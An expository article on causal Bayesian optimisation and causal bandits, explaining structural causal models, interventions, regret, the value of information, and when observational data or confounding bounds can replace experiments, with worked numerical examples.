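# Learning causal structure while running experiments: when optimisation needs interventional data and when it does not

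## Causal models, interventions and regret

Causal experimentation for decision-making is the study of how to act well on a system while still learning what causes what in it. It draws on causal inference, the statistics of experiments and decision theory. The problem arises when a clinician picks a drug dose that affects a patient's health through metabolic pathways, an engineer tunes a production line, or a biologist silences genes to try to make a cell produce more of a protein. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, use the clinician and the engineer as examples, and warn that an optimiser relying on correlation alone can recommend actions that look promising in past records but fail or do harm when used.

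Each trial uses up resources, such as a patient's time, a batch of material or weeks in the laboratory. It can serve three purposes. It can refine the estimate of a known effect, such as how far blood pressure falls per milligram of a drug. It can help determine the causal graph, which shows which variables directly cause which. It can also produce a good outcome now, for the current patient. Sometimes one trial does all three, but the purposes often conflict. Repeating the best treatment so far tends to produce good outcomes but reveals little about the alternatives. Setting the value of a variable that turns out to be only a symptom gives some information about the graph, but doesn't treat the disease. A trial's value of information is how much the knowledge gained from it improves the eventual choice.

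### Equations, graphs and the do-operator

A structural causal model describes a system with one equation per variable:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Paᵢ denotes the parents of Vᵢ, the variables that directly cause it, and Uᵢ denotes noise, the influences from outside the model. The sign := marks a one-way assignment from causes to effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, leaving out the noise. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if the igniter is on. Meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame, from raw at 0 to well done at 3.

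The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. It must contain no cycles, so no variable is its own indirect cause. The graph holds less information than the equations, since it shows that the flame depends on the gas level but not how steeply. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. If we add a variable for gas pressure at the burner, the arrow from gas level to flame may become two arrows, one from gas level to pressure and one from pressure to flame.

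An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. Suppose the knob is at 3, the igniter is on and the meat is cooking toward well done, and someone overrides the burner and holds the flame at 1 by other means. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention can affect only variables downstream of the one it sets. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow that points into the flame.

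If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution of the variables without interventions is the product of the terms P(Vᵢ | Paᵢ), one for each variable. The intervention do(X = x) removes the term for X and sets X to x in the remaining terms. This is why E[Y | X = x], the expected outcome among cases where X happened to equal x, can differ from E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected outcome when somebody makes X equal x.

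### Hard, soft and shift interventions

A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft intervention changes how the variable responds to them and leaves the arrows in the causal graph in place. In the notation of *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019), a hard intervention replaces fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ) with a new function of only noise and W, which is whatever the experimenter sets. A soft intervention keeps the parents, Paᵢ, among the inputs. Hard interventions are also called "surgical", "ideal", "independent" or "structural", and soft ones "dependent" or "parametric". *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives a perfect gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

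Eberhardt and Scheines explain in *Interventions and Causal Inference* why an experimenter might settle for a soft intervention. A drug trial can assign treatment by a coin flip, which is a hard intervention because the coin alone determines who takes the drug. Assigning people's incomes by coin flip would be very expensive, and it would be unethical to leave some of them with too little to live on. An experimenter could instead add $10,000 a year to whatever each person already earns. This is a soft intervention because education and family background would still influence income.

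That raise is a shift intervention, the simplest soft intervention. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) defines a shift as adding a fixed amount δ to the right-hand side of the variable's equation. *SCOUT* (2026) describes it as a change in the mean of the noise term, which is equivalent when the noise is additive.

### Hidden causes and unlucky cancellations

A latent confounder is an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a casino example from Bareinboim and colleagues, in which two hidden binary variables influence both which of two slot machines a gambler is inclined to play and whether the machine pays out. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 percent of the time on either machine. If someone assigned them a machine regardless of their inclination, they would win 30 percent of the time. Collecting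 more records of gamblers who follow their inclination would only make the 15 percent estimate more precise.

A hard intervention on the choice of machine removes the misleading correlation because it cuts the arrow from the hidden cause to the choice. A soft intervention leaves both the arrow and the correlation in place. If the common causes are recorded, statistical adjustment can sometimes correct for them without an experiment.

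Many methods assume causal sufficiency, meaning that there are no latent confounders among the variables under study. Eberhardt and Scheines call this assumption unrealistic in most cases, since researchers rarely measure every common cause. However, it substantially reduces the number of candidate graphs, and much of the theory depends on it.

Learning a graph from data requires two further assumptions that link arrows to correlations. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything not downstream of it once the values of its parents are known. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. It fails when two causal paths cancel exactly. Suppose a fertiliser raises yield by 2 units directly but also adds one unit of weeds, and each unit of weeds lowers yield by 2. Fertiliser and yield would then look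 unrelated, and a method that assumes faithfulness would miss both paths. In linear models, such cancellation happens only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless treats faithfulness not as a truth about causation but as a methodological rule for preferring a graph that implies an independence to one that merely permits it.

### What observation leaves open

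Even with all these assumptions in place and unlimited data, observation may not settle the graph. Take two variables and two models. In the first, X causes Y:

X := U₁, Y := X + U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are independent normal noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. In the second, Y causes X:

Y := W₁, X := Y/2 + W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are independent normal noise terms with mean 0 and variances 2 and ½. A little arithmetic gives the same result for both: X has variance 1, Y has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and the joint distribution is normal. The two models therefore produce identical observational data, down to the last decimal.

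The two models have completely different implications for what the experimenter should do. Suppose Y is the reward, the outcome the experimenter wants to raise, and the experimenter sets X to 2. The expected reward rises from 0 to 2 in the first model but stays at 0 in the second, because there the intervention cuts the only arrow, which runs from Y to X. An experimenter who holds X at 2 for enough trials and averages Y will learn which model is right and whether X is worth changing.

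Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. X → Y and Y → X make up the smallest interesting one. With three variables, Eberhardt (2008), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, gives a class of three graphs. In each of them X and Z are correlated, and the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of Y. An experimenter who randomises Y can tell all three apart from the correlations that survive:

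| True graph | X and Y still correlated? | Y and Z still correlated? |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | no | yes |
| X ← Y → Z | yes | yes |
| X ← Y ← Z | yes | no |

The graph X → Y ← Z is not in this class. It makes X and Z independent overall but dependent among cases with the same value of Y. No other graph without latent confounders has this pattern, so observational data alone identify the graph. Under stronger assumptions about the equations, such as linear effects with non-normal noise, observational data can also distinguish between graphs in the same class.

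The choice of target matters as much as the decision to intervene. In another of Eberhardt's examples, the only open question is whether X causes Y or the two are unconnected. Randomising X answers it, but randomising Y does not, because X and Y would then be independent under either hypothesis.

### Arms and regret

So far the aim has been to find the right graph. When the aim is good outcomes, the standard framework is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who was motivated by the choice of which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial. In each of T rounds, the learner plays one of K arms and sees a random reward from it, but does not see what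 the other arms would have given.

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) treats each intervention as an arm. Its example is a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can control at most one of the three, setting it high or low, and the weather determines the rest. She therefore has seven arms, six interventions and the option of doing nothing, written do(). Unlike the gambler, she also sees the values of the variables she left alone.

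The number of arms grows quickly when an experimenter can set several variables together. In *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026), an arm is a choice of variables and a value for each. With ten binary variables, there are 120 ways to choose three of them and eight ways to set each trio, which makes 960 arms. If the graph is known, the experimenter can shorten the list by keeping only arms that intervene on possibly optimal minimal intervention sets (POMIS).

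Regret measures how far the learner falls short of someone who knew the best arm from the start. Write μ(a) for the expected reward of arm a, M for the largest of these expected rewards, and aₜ for the arm the learner plays in round t. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over all rounds:

R(T) = T·M − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Simple regret ignores what happened along the way and looks only at the arm â that the learner recommends at the end:

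r(T) = M − E[μ(â)]

Suppose one treatment cures 60 percent of patients and another 50 percent, and a trial gives each to 50 people. The cumulative regret is 5: on average, five patients stay ill who would have recovered on the better drug. The simple regret is 0.1 times the probability that the trial ends by recommending the worse one. Lattimore and colleagues consider simple regret the right measure when, as in drug or policy testing, a fixed experimental budget comes first and a permanent policy follows. When every patient in the trial counts as much as those who come later, cumulative regret is the natural choice. (Terminology varies here too: some authors use "simple regret" for the shortfall in a single round.)

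Simple regret and cumulative regret are loosely related. If the learner recommends the arm from a randomly chosen past round, the expected simple regret is the expected cumulative regret divided by T, so low cumulative regret leads to a decent recommendation. A better recommendation may require more cumulative regret. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that a tighter bound on cumulative regret raises the smallest achievable simple regret, and finds that playing all arms equally often is a good benchmark when there are many rounds.

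### Exploration, exploitation and optimism

A learner who wants low cumulative regret faces the exploration-exploitation trade-off between playing the arm that looks best now and trying another that might turn out better. Always playing the current favourite can leave the learner stuck on a worse arm. For example, if the better drug fails its first patient and the worse one cures its first, a doctor who always prescribes the drug with the higher average may never return to the better drug. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces this problem to the fact that, unlike in passive learning, the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes.

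In upper confidence bound (UCB) play, a standard method, the learner tries each arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. In the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which assumes rewards between 0 and 1, the margin is √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has played the arm. With T = 1,000, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 400 plays scores about 0.79, and one that has averaged 0.5 over 100 plays scores about 0.87, so the learner plays the second. If the second arm is in fact worse, more plays will shrink its margin until its score falls below the first arm's. As long as every average stays within its margin of the arm's true mean, the learner never plays an arm whose mean is below the best arm's by more than twice its current margin.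 An arm with n plays therefore adds at most a constant times n·√(log T / n) = √(n log T) to the regret. The sum over all K arms is largest when each gets an equal share of the T rounds, which gives a bound of order √(KT log T). No method can do better than order √(KT) in the worst case.

In this worst case, regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so quadrupling the arms doubles the regret. For the 960 arms above, knowing in advance which three variables to set would leave eight arms and divide the bound by about eleven. This is one reason to care about the causal graph even when only reward matters.

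### Beliefs about graphs and functions

Many of the methods that combine the two aims are Bayesian: they represent what the experimenter does not know as a probability distribution. A posterior over graphs assigns each candidate graph G a probability given the data D, by Bayes' rule:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G)

Suppose the graphs X → Y and Y → X each start with probability one half. Observational data that both graphs predict equally well leave these probabilities unchanged. An experimental result that is four times as probable under X → Y as under Y → X changes them to 0.8 and 0.2.

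Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains. In bits, it is the sum over graphs of −p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each graph. Two equally likely graphs give 1 bit, and a split of 0.8 and 0.2 gives about 0.72. Eberhardt counts 29,281 possible graphs on five variables and works through an equivalence class containing 12 of them. If all graphs are equally likely at the start and observation narrows them to that class, the entropy falls from about 14.8 bits to about 3.6, and only experiments or stronger assumptions can remove the rest.

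When an intervention is a dose or a temperature, there are infinitely many arms, so the experimenter has to estimate the effects of untried doses from those already tried. A Gaussian process does this by placing a probability distribution over whole functions. Its main ingredient is a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together, usually more strongly the closer the inputs are. After some measurements, it gives a posterior mean, which is the best guess, and a posterior standard deviation at every dose. With prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and one exact measurement y₁ at dose x₁, the posterior mean at dose x is k(x, x₁)·y₁ and the variance is 1 − k(x, x₁)². The standard deviation is therefore zero at the measured dose. At a nearby dose where the kernel equals 0.8, a measurement of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of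 0.6. Far from the measured dose, both return to their prior values. UCB carries over directly, and Huang and colleagues give the rule as choosing the input with the highest sum of the posterior mean and a multiple of the posterior standard deviation.

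## What an experiment is worth to a decision

Whether another trial is worth running depends on what the experimenter would do with the result, so the entropy of their beliefs about the causal graph is not enough to decide it. Howard (1966) made this point in *Information Value Theory*, criticising attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to problems of choice. He argued that a measure built only from probabilities cannot capture how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to act. For example, if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either event carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, even though the loss matters far more.

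### Choosing before and after the result

The standard calculation appears in Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Write a for an action, θ for the unknown state of the world (for instance, which causal graph is true), u(a, θ) for the utility of the action in that state, and z for the result of an experiment. The value of the experiment is

V = E_z[ max_a E[u(a, θ) | z] ] − max_a E[u(a, θ)]

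The second term is the expected utility of the best action under present beliefs. To calculate the first term, the experimenter updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule for each possible result and finds the action that would then be best. The first term is the average of the resulting best expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each result, and gives the expected utility of choosing after the experiment.

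Raiffa and Schlaifer then subtract the expected cost of the experiment to get its net gain. This requires costs and benefits that can be added in a common unit, which need not be money. In one of their examples, the director of a clinic is deciding whether to replace an old drug with a new one, and counts both the stakes and the cost of a trial in patients cured. Suppose the old drug cures 50 percent of patients, the new one is equally likely to cure 40 or 55 percent, and the decision affects 1,000 patients. The new drug's expected cure rate is 47.5 percent, so without more information the director would keep the old one. If the director could find out the new drug's actual cure rate, there would be an even chance of switching and gaining 50 cures, so knowing it is worth 25 cures on average. Giving the new drug to 60 trial patients would mean 1.5 fewer cures on average.

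Those 25 cures are the expected value of perfect information, which Howard calls the value of clairvoyance. A real trial is worth less because it leaves some doubt about the cure rate, so the director should give up at most 25 cures to run any trial. Howard compares clairvoyance to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers judge real ones.

His main example shows how much this value can differ from the amount of uncertainty. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the cost would add 1/96 to that profit, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range of the cost, and so one more bit of entropy, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much.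 This is because a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost gives it much less control over the profit.

### Never negative, sometimes zero

A free result can't have negative expected value, because the experimenter can always ignore it. Let a′ be the best action under present beliefs. After any result z, the best action under the updated beliefs has an expected utility at least as high as that of a′. The updated expected utility of a′, averaged over all results, equals its present expected utility, so the first term of V is at least as large as the second.

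Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a geometric version of the argument. The expected utility of any fixed action is a linear function of the probabilities of the states. The best achievable expected utility is the highest of these lines at each point, so it is a convex function that bends upward where the best action changes. The beliefs an experimenter might hold after seeing the result average to the present belief, and the average of a convex function over those possible beliefs is never below its value at the present belief. If a single action remains best after every possible result, the possible beliefs all lie on the same straight piece, the two values are equal, and V is zero.

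The guarantee holds on average, so a particular result may still lead to a worse outcome. In a 1967 follow-up, Howard worked out the whole distribution of the change in profit for the bidding problem. Learning the company's own cost leaves profit unchanged with probability 19/32 and lowers it with probability 7/32, for example when the company learns that its cost is low and cuts a bid that would have won anyway. The guarantee also assumes that the experimenter's probabilities are the right ones to average over, and someone who updates on a wrong model can be worse off on average for having run the experiment.

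Sometimes a graph alone shows that an observation is worthless. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test for a single decision and for variables that the decision doesn't affect. The test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, as if the decision-maker could see it, and checks whether the variable could still carry information about the part of the utility that the decision influences, given the choice and everything else the decision-maker sees. If it couldn't, its value is zero in every model with that graph; otherwise, its value is positive in at least one. In a grade-prediction example, gender fails the test because it provides no useful information about the university grade. The test can't rank the variables that pass it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) shows that once the value of perfect information is known for some variables, the graph can supply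 upper or lower bounds for others with little computation. It proposes using such comparisons to guide which data to gather and which model structures to search over.

### Two graphs and one available action

The same calculation applies when the unknown state is the graph. Let X and Y be binary, with Y = 1 the good outcome. In the observational data, X = 1 half the time, and Y = 1 in 80 percent of cases with X = 1 and 20 percent of cases with X = 0. There are no latent confounders, so either X causes Y or Y causes X, and the data fit both graphs equally well. The experimenter assigns probability q to the graph in which X causes Y.

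Left alone, the system produces the good outcome half the time. Setting X to 1 raises that to 0.8 if X causes Y and leaves it at 0.5 if Y causes X. The intervention costs c, in units where one good outcome is worth 1, with c between 0 and 0.3. (Setting X to 0 never helps.) An experimenter who must choose now can expect to gain 0.3q − c from intervening and 0 from doing nothing. One who first learns the direction intervenes only if X causes Y, and so expects to gain q(0.3 − c). The value of learning the direction is the difference:

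V = q(0.3 − c) − max(0, 0.3q − c)

If the experimenter would otherwise intervene, which happens when 0.3q is greater than c, this simplifies to (1 − q)c, the expected saving from not paying for a useless intervention. If the experimenter would otherwise do nothing, it is q(0.3 − c), the expected gain from an intervention that would have gone untried. For q = 0.5, the values are:

| Cost c | Expected gain, choosing now | Expected gain, direction known | Value of learning the direction |
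|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of the table has one bit of uncertainty about the graph. When the intervention is free, knowing the direction is worth nothing, because setting X to 1 helps under one graph and does no harm under the other. This knowledge is worth most at c = 0.15, where the experimenter is indifferent between intervening and leaving X alone. At c = 0.1, its value is largest when q = 1/3, at about 0.067, although entropy is largest at q = 1/2. Murphy's *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure* selects interventions to learn the structure as quickly as possible. A score of that kind, such as expected information gain, would be the same in every row.

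Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, analyses the same pair of graphs using the example of a job-training programme. Trainees find work more often than others, either because training helps or because people with good prospects sign up for it. Kaptein finds that uncertainty about the causal direction matters when it is moderate to high, the two graphs imply substantially different effects, and the loss is sensitive to the size of the effect. If similar policies are best under both graphs, the uncertainty does not matter however large it is, as in the top row of the table.

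Kaptein mainly criticises picking the more probable graph and treating it as true. With q = 0.6 and c = 0.2, this approach favours intervening because X probably causes Y, but intervening loses 0.02 on average. With q = 0.4 and c = 0.1, it favours not intervening, although intervening would gain 0.02 on average. Weighting each graph by its probability gives the right choice in both cases, but deciding whether to investigate further requires V.

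### Repeated use and the break-even horizon

A causal direction stays the same between uses, so an experimenter who learns it once can apply it many times. If the choice will come up N more times, and the experimenter would otherwise settle it permanently now, learning the direction is worth N × V. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's clinic, the stakes likewise grow in proportion to the number of patients the decision affects. An experiment that settles the direction at a cost of K is then worth running only if N is greater than K/V. With q = 0.5, c = 0.1 and K = 2, the break-even horizon is 40 uses. At c = 0, V is zero, so no number of uses can justify an experiment with even a tiny cost.

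However, N × V overstates the value of an experiment when the experimenter sees the outcome of each use. At q = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the best action on present beliefs is to set X to 1, which also tests the causal direction. A good outcome raises q to about 0.62, and a bad one lowers it to about 0.29, below the 1/3 needed to justify intervening again. The expected reward is also 0.05 higher than for doing nothing. (Setting X to 0 would be equally informative but would lower the expected reward.) Ordinary use will therefore largely replace a separate experiment, so there is little reason to run one. This does not hold for every problem, because in some the actions that reveal the graph earn no reward.

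Even here, the two aims conflict once q is low enough. At q = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the best action for a single round is to leave X alone, which reveals nothing about the direction. Setting X to 1 once loses 0.025 in expectation. If the outcome is good, q rises to about 0.35, just high enough to justify intervening again. If it is bad, the experimenter goes back to leaving X alone. The expected improvement is 0.0025 per later use, so it takes ten later uses to make up the initial loss.

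That figure assumes that the experimenter decides after one trial. An experimenter who keeps learning could instead set X to 1 until the first bad outcome and then leave it alone. The expected gains in successive rounds, allowing for the chance of having stopped, are −0.025, 0.0025, 0.013 and 0.016. The total becomes positive in the fourth round, so the first trial is worthwhile with only three later uses. Much of its value comes from the later trials it might justify, which a calculation covering only one experiment leaves out.

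### Learning only what the decision needs

A causal learner with a limited budget should not spend it on facts about the graph that are of no use to any decision. Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, mention in passing that people may adjust their causal learning to the decisions they anticipate. Their experiments tested whether people make good choices using the causes they have learned, and the results show that a good choice can require little causal knowledge.

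Forty-eight students played plant biologists trying to make flowers bloom. They watched a series of cases with two fertilisers, chose one fertiliser to apply, and earned a dollar if the flower bloomed. In one condition, the first fertiliser made 75 percent of flowers bloom and the second did nothing; 45 of the 48 students chose the first. In the other, both worked but the first was much stronger, and 39 chose it. The students' ratings of causal strength, on a scale from −100 to 100, were much less accurate than their choices. They gave the useless fertiliser an average of −23, as if it prevented blooming. They rated the weaker of the two working fertilisers at −10, although it raised the blooming rate by 20 percentage points. These errors had little effect on their earnings because the choice depended only on which fertiliser was stronger, and most of them had that right.

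With different payoffs, participants would have needed to know more. In a second experiment, fertiliser acted by adding nitrogen to the soil, and participants could apply either one. A bloom paid three dollars if they had used fertiliser and one dollar if they had used nitrogen. Nitrogen was more likely to work, so a participant who knew only the ranking would have picked the option with the lower expected payoff. To choose well, they had to know whether fertiliser worked at least a third as often as nitrogen. Of the 16 participants who were told the probabilities outright, 11 chose fertiliser.

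Nichols and Danks told all the participants in advance that they would have to intervene, so none of this shows that the upcoming choice shaped what people learned. *Constructing Causal Stories* provides more direct evidence. In three experiments, participants systematically forgot or misremembered details that were irrelevant to their goal. The causal story they settled on then influenced how they applied what they knew to new situations.

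However, learners rarely know all the decisions they will face. An experimenter who doesn't learn the causal direction between X and Y because intervening is free will regret it if the price later rises to 0.1. The formula for V can include this possibility only if the experimenter can list the possible future decisions and assign them probabilities. People don't seem to prepare for such changes by learning more. *Human dynamic control under changing goals* (2020) begins with the idea that a causal model helps an agent adapt when its goals change. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, information about changing goals affected neither how well participants inferred the causal structure nor how well they controlled the system. Simple reactive policies described their behaviour better. Relying on such policies may be sensible or a mistake, depending on how hard the causal model would have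 been to learn.

### Why long horizons defeat exact calculation

The four-round calculation above was easy because the experimenter's beliefs could be summarised by a single number, q, and only one of the informative actions, setting X to 1, was ever worth taking. In general, the value of a first experiment depends on the best second experiment after each of its results, which depends on the best third, and so on. A farmer who chooses among seven interventions each season, with a crop that either succeeds or fails, faces 14¹⁰ possible histories over ten seasons, or nearly 300 billion.

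Many of these histories are equivalent. If seasons are independent and the farmer records only the intervention and the crop, the order of events doesn't matter, and the farmer only needs to count the successes and failures of each intervention. That leaves about 1.1 million cases after ten seasons and about 4 × 10¹⁶ after a hundred. A farmer who also records temperature and moisture has far more to keep track of, and one who can choose any dose of a nutrient has infinitely many interventions to compare.

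Raiffa and Schlaifer choose prior distributions that keep the same mathematical form after any result, so that one formula gives the value of the best action in every case. Without this, they warn, repeating the analysis for each possible result is prohibitive unless there are very few results. The method helps much less when the graph is unknown, because the experimenter must carry a separate probability, and separate beliefs about effect strengths, for every graph that remains possible. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Exact answers exist mainly for much simpler problems. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) describes the best rule for when to stop sampling under very general assumptions, but gives explicit solutions only for problems with two actions, random sampling and costs that rise linearly.

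Raiffa and Schlaifer call it hopeless to look for the best of all possible plans. They recommend narrowing the options by judgement first, then calculating only where it is likely to be worthwhile. The value of perfect information helps with this because it can be computed without a tree of future results, and any experiment that costs more than that value can be ruled out.

The most common shortcut is to value each experiment as if it were the last. This overstates the break-even horizon and can miss experiments that are valuable only in combination. Suppose setting X subtracts 0.2 from the reward, and adds 0.3 only if X causes M and M causes Y. Each arrow exists with probability one half, independently of the other. Learning that one arrow exists raises the expected addition from 0.075 to 0.15, which is still less than 0.2, so the experimenter still wouldn't set X. Learning about both arrows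 is worth 0.025, but an experimenter who looks only one experiment ahead would investigate neither.

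## When observational data are enough

An experimenter who already has records of a system should check whether they are enough to choose an intervention before running another trial. The answer depends on the causal graph. An interventional mean such as E[Y | do(X = x)] is identifiable if all models that share the graph and fit the observational data give it the same value. With enough records, the experimenter can then learn it without an experiment. If two such models give different values for the mean, collecting more records of the same kind won't help determine which is right.

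### Adjusting for a common cause

The best-known way to compute an interventional mean from records is backdoor adjustment. For a set of recorded variables Z,

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The formula groups the records by their value of Z, averages the outcome among the cases with X = x in each group, and weights each average by the group's share of the whole population. It is valid if Z meets the backdoor criterion, which requires that no variable in Z is downstream of X and that holding Z fixed removes all correlation between X and Y due to paths that begin with an arrow into X. If there are no latent confounders and Y is not a cause of X, the parents of X meet the criterion.

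Suppose X is whether a patient takes a drug, Y is whether the patient recovers, and Z is whether the illness is severe. Half the patients are severely ill, and doctors mostly give the drug to them.

| Illness | Share taking the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (Z = 0) | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe (Z = 1) | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Four in five of the patients who took the drug were severe cases, so their overall recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. Among those who did not take it, the rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The raw rates favour withholding the drug, which is the wrong choice because the drug helps both groups. Adjusting for severity weights mild and severe cases equally for both treatments, which gives recovery rates of 0.65 with the drug and 0.55 without it.

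Adjusting for too many variables can be as misleading as adjusting for too few. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) gives an example in which Y = −X₁ + 2X₂ − X₃ plus noise, and each unit of X₂ adds 0.8 to both X₁ and X₃. A regression of Y on all three variables gives X₂ the largest coefficient, 2. But raising X₂ by one unit raises Y by only 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, because the intervention also changes X₁ and X₃, which the regression holds fixed. Lowering X₁ or X₃ by one unit has a larger effect, raising Y by 1.

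Sometimes no recorded set meets the backdoor criterion and the effect is identifiable anyway. The do-calculus, Judea Pearl's set of three rules for turning expressions that contain do(·) into ordinary conditional probabilities, covers these cases. It is complete, as Zhang and Bareinboim note in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017): if the rules can't produce a formula, none exists. Suppose severity went unrecorded, but the drug worked entirely by changing a measured blood level M that severity did not otherwise affect. The effect of the drug on M is then free of confounding, and the effect of M on recovery becomes computable after adjusting for who took the drug. Chaining the two gives

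P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, m) · P(x′)

Both formulas need records of every combination that appears in them. If doctors never gave the drug to mild cases, the 90 percent in the table would be unknown, however many patients the records covered. Both formulas also assume that the graph is correct. Huang and colleagues distinguish two problems. If the graph is right but the effect is not identifiable, a sound procedure detects this and does not try to estimate the effect from the records. If the graph is wrong, the procedure may return a biased estimate with high confidence.

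### Bounds when the common cause is hidden

Suppose that nobody recorded severity or any blood level. The records show only that half the patients took the drug and that 50 percent of them recovered, compared with 70 percent of the others. The model with hidden severity and a model with no common cause fit these figures equally well, but the drug is the better choice in the first model and does harm in the second.

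The records still limit what the recovery rates could be. Patients who took the drug and recovered make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the population. If everyone took it, these patients would still recover. The half who did not take it might all have recovered with it, or none of them might have. The recovery rate under do(X = 1) therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The same reasoning puts the rate under do(X = 0) between 0.35 and 0.85. In general, for an outcome of 0 or 1,

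P(X = x, Y = 1) ≤ E[Y | do(X = x)] ≤ P(X = x, Y = 1) + P(X ≠ x)

These bounds assume nothing about the hidden causes. Their width is the share of cases that received some other treatment, so more records make the estimates of the endpoints more precise but don't bring the endpoints closer together.

Such bounds alone can never exclude an arm x. The lower bound for any other arm x′ is at most P(X = x′), which is at most P(X ≠ x), which is at most the upper bound for x.

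### How loose bounds save trials

Zhang and Bareinboim show that bounds too loose to exclude an arm can still greatly reduce the experimentation needed. Their method is a version of UCB, which always plays the arm with the highest optimistic score. It first drops any arm whose upper bound is below another arm's lower bound, then caps each remaining arm's score at that arm's upper bound.

In one simulation, two arms have true means of 0.66 and 0.36, and confounded records give bounds of 0.03 to 0.76 for the first and 0.21 to 0.51 for the second. The intervals overlap, so the bounds alone don't rule out either arm. But the second arm's score can never exceed 0.51, while the first arm's score is almost always above its true mean of 0.66. The learner therefore plays the second arm only if unusually low early rewards push the first arm's score below 0.51. The learner doesn't need to know in advance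 that the best mean is 0.66.

The table gives the average cumulative regret over 5,000 rounds for this and two other tasks. In the second task, the records come from experiments on a variable that affects the reward only by changing X, as when researchers randomly encourage some patients to take a drug. In the third, the records come from experiments on X, but the learner can set only a variable upstream of X.

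| Records | True means | Bounds | Regret with bounds | Regret from scratch | Regret with records taken at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded choices | 0.66 and 0.36 | 0.03–0.76 and 0.21–0.51 | 0.47 | 17.97 | 1,499.70 |
| Randomised encouragement | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.48–0.61 and 0.70–0.83 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 799.84 |
| Experiments on X only | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0–0.61 for both | 23.70 | 22.51 | 999.80 |

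In the first task, each play of the worse arm yields 0.3 less reward than the better arm, so the bounds cut the number of such plays from about 60 to fewer than two. In the second, the graph supports tighter bounds that exclude the worse arm before the first round. In the third, the bounds are the same for both arms, so they don't help. A learner that takes the records at face value plays the worse arm in nearly every round of all three tasks.

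The theory matches this pattern. The algorithm never plays a suboptimal arm whose upper bound lies below another arm's lower bound. If the arm's upper bound is not that low but is still below the best arm's true mean, the expected number of plays grows at most like log log T, which is nearly constant. If its upper bound is above the best mean, the number grows like log T, as in ordinary UCB, and Zhang and Bareinboim prove that no reasonable strategy can improve on that rate. The drug example is in this last group because withholding the drug has an upper bound of 0.85, above the drug's true recovery rate of 0.65, so the records would not shorten a trial.

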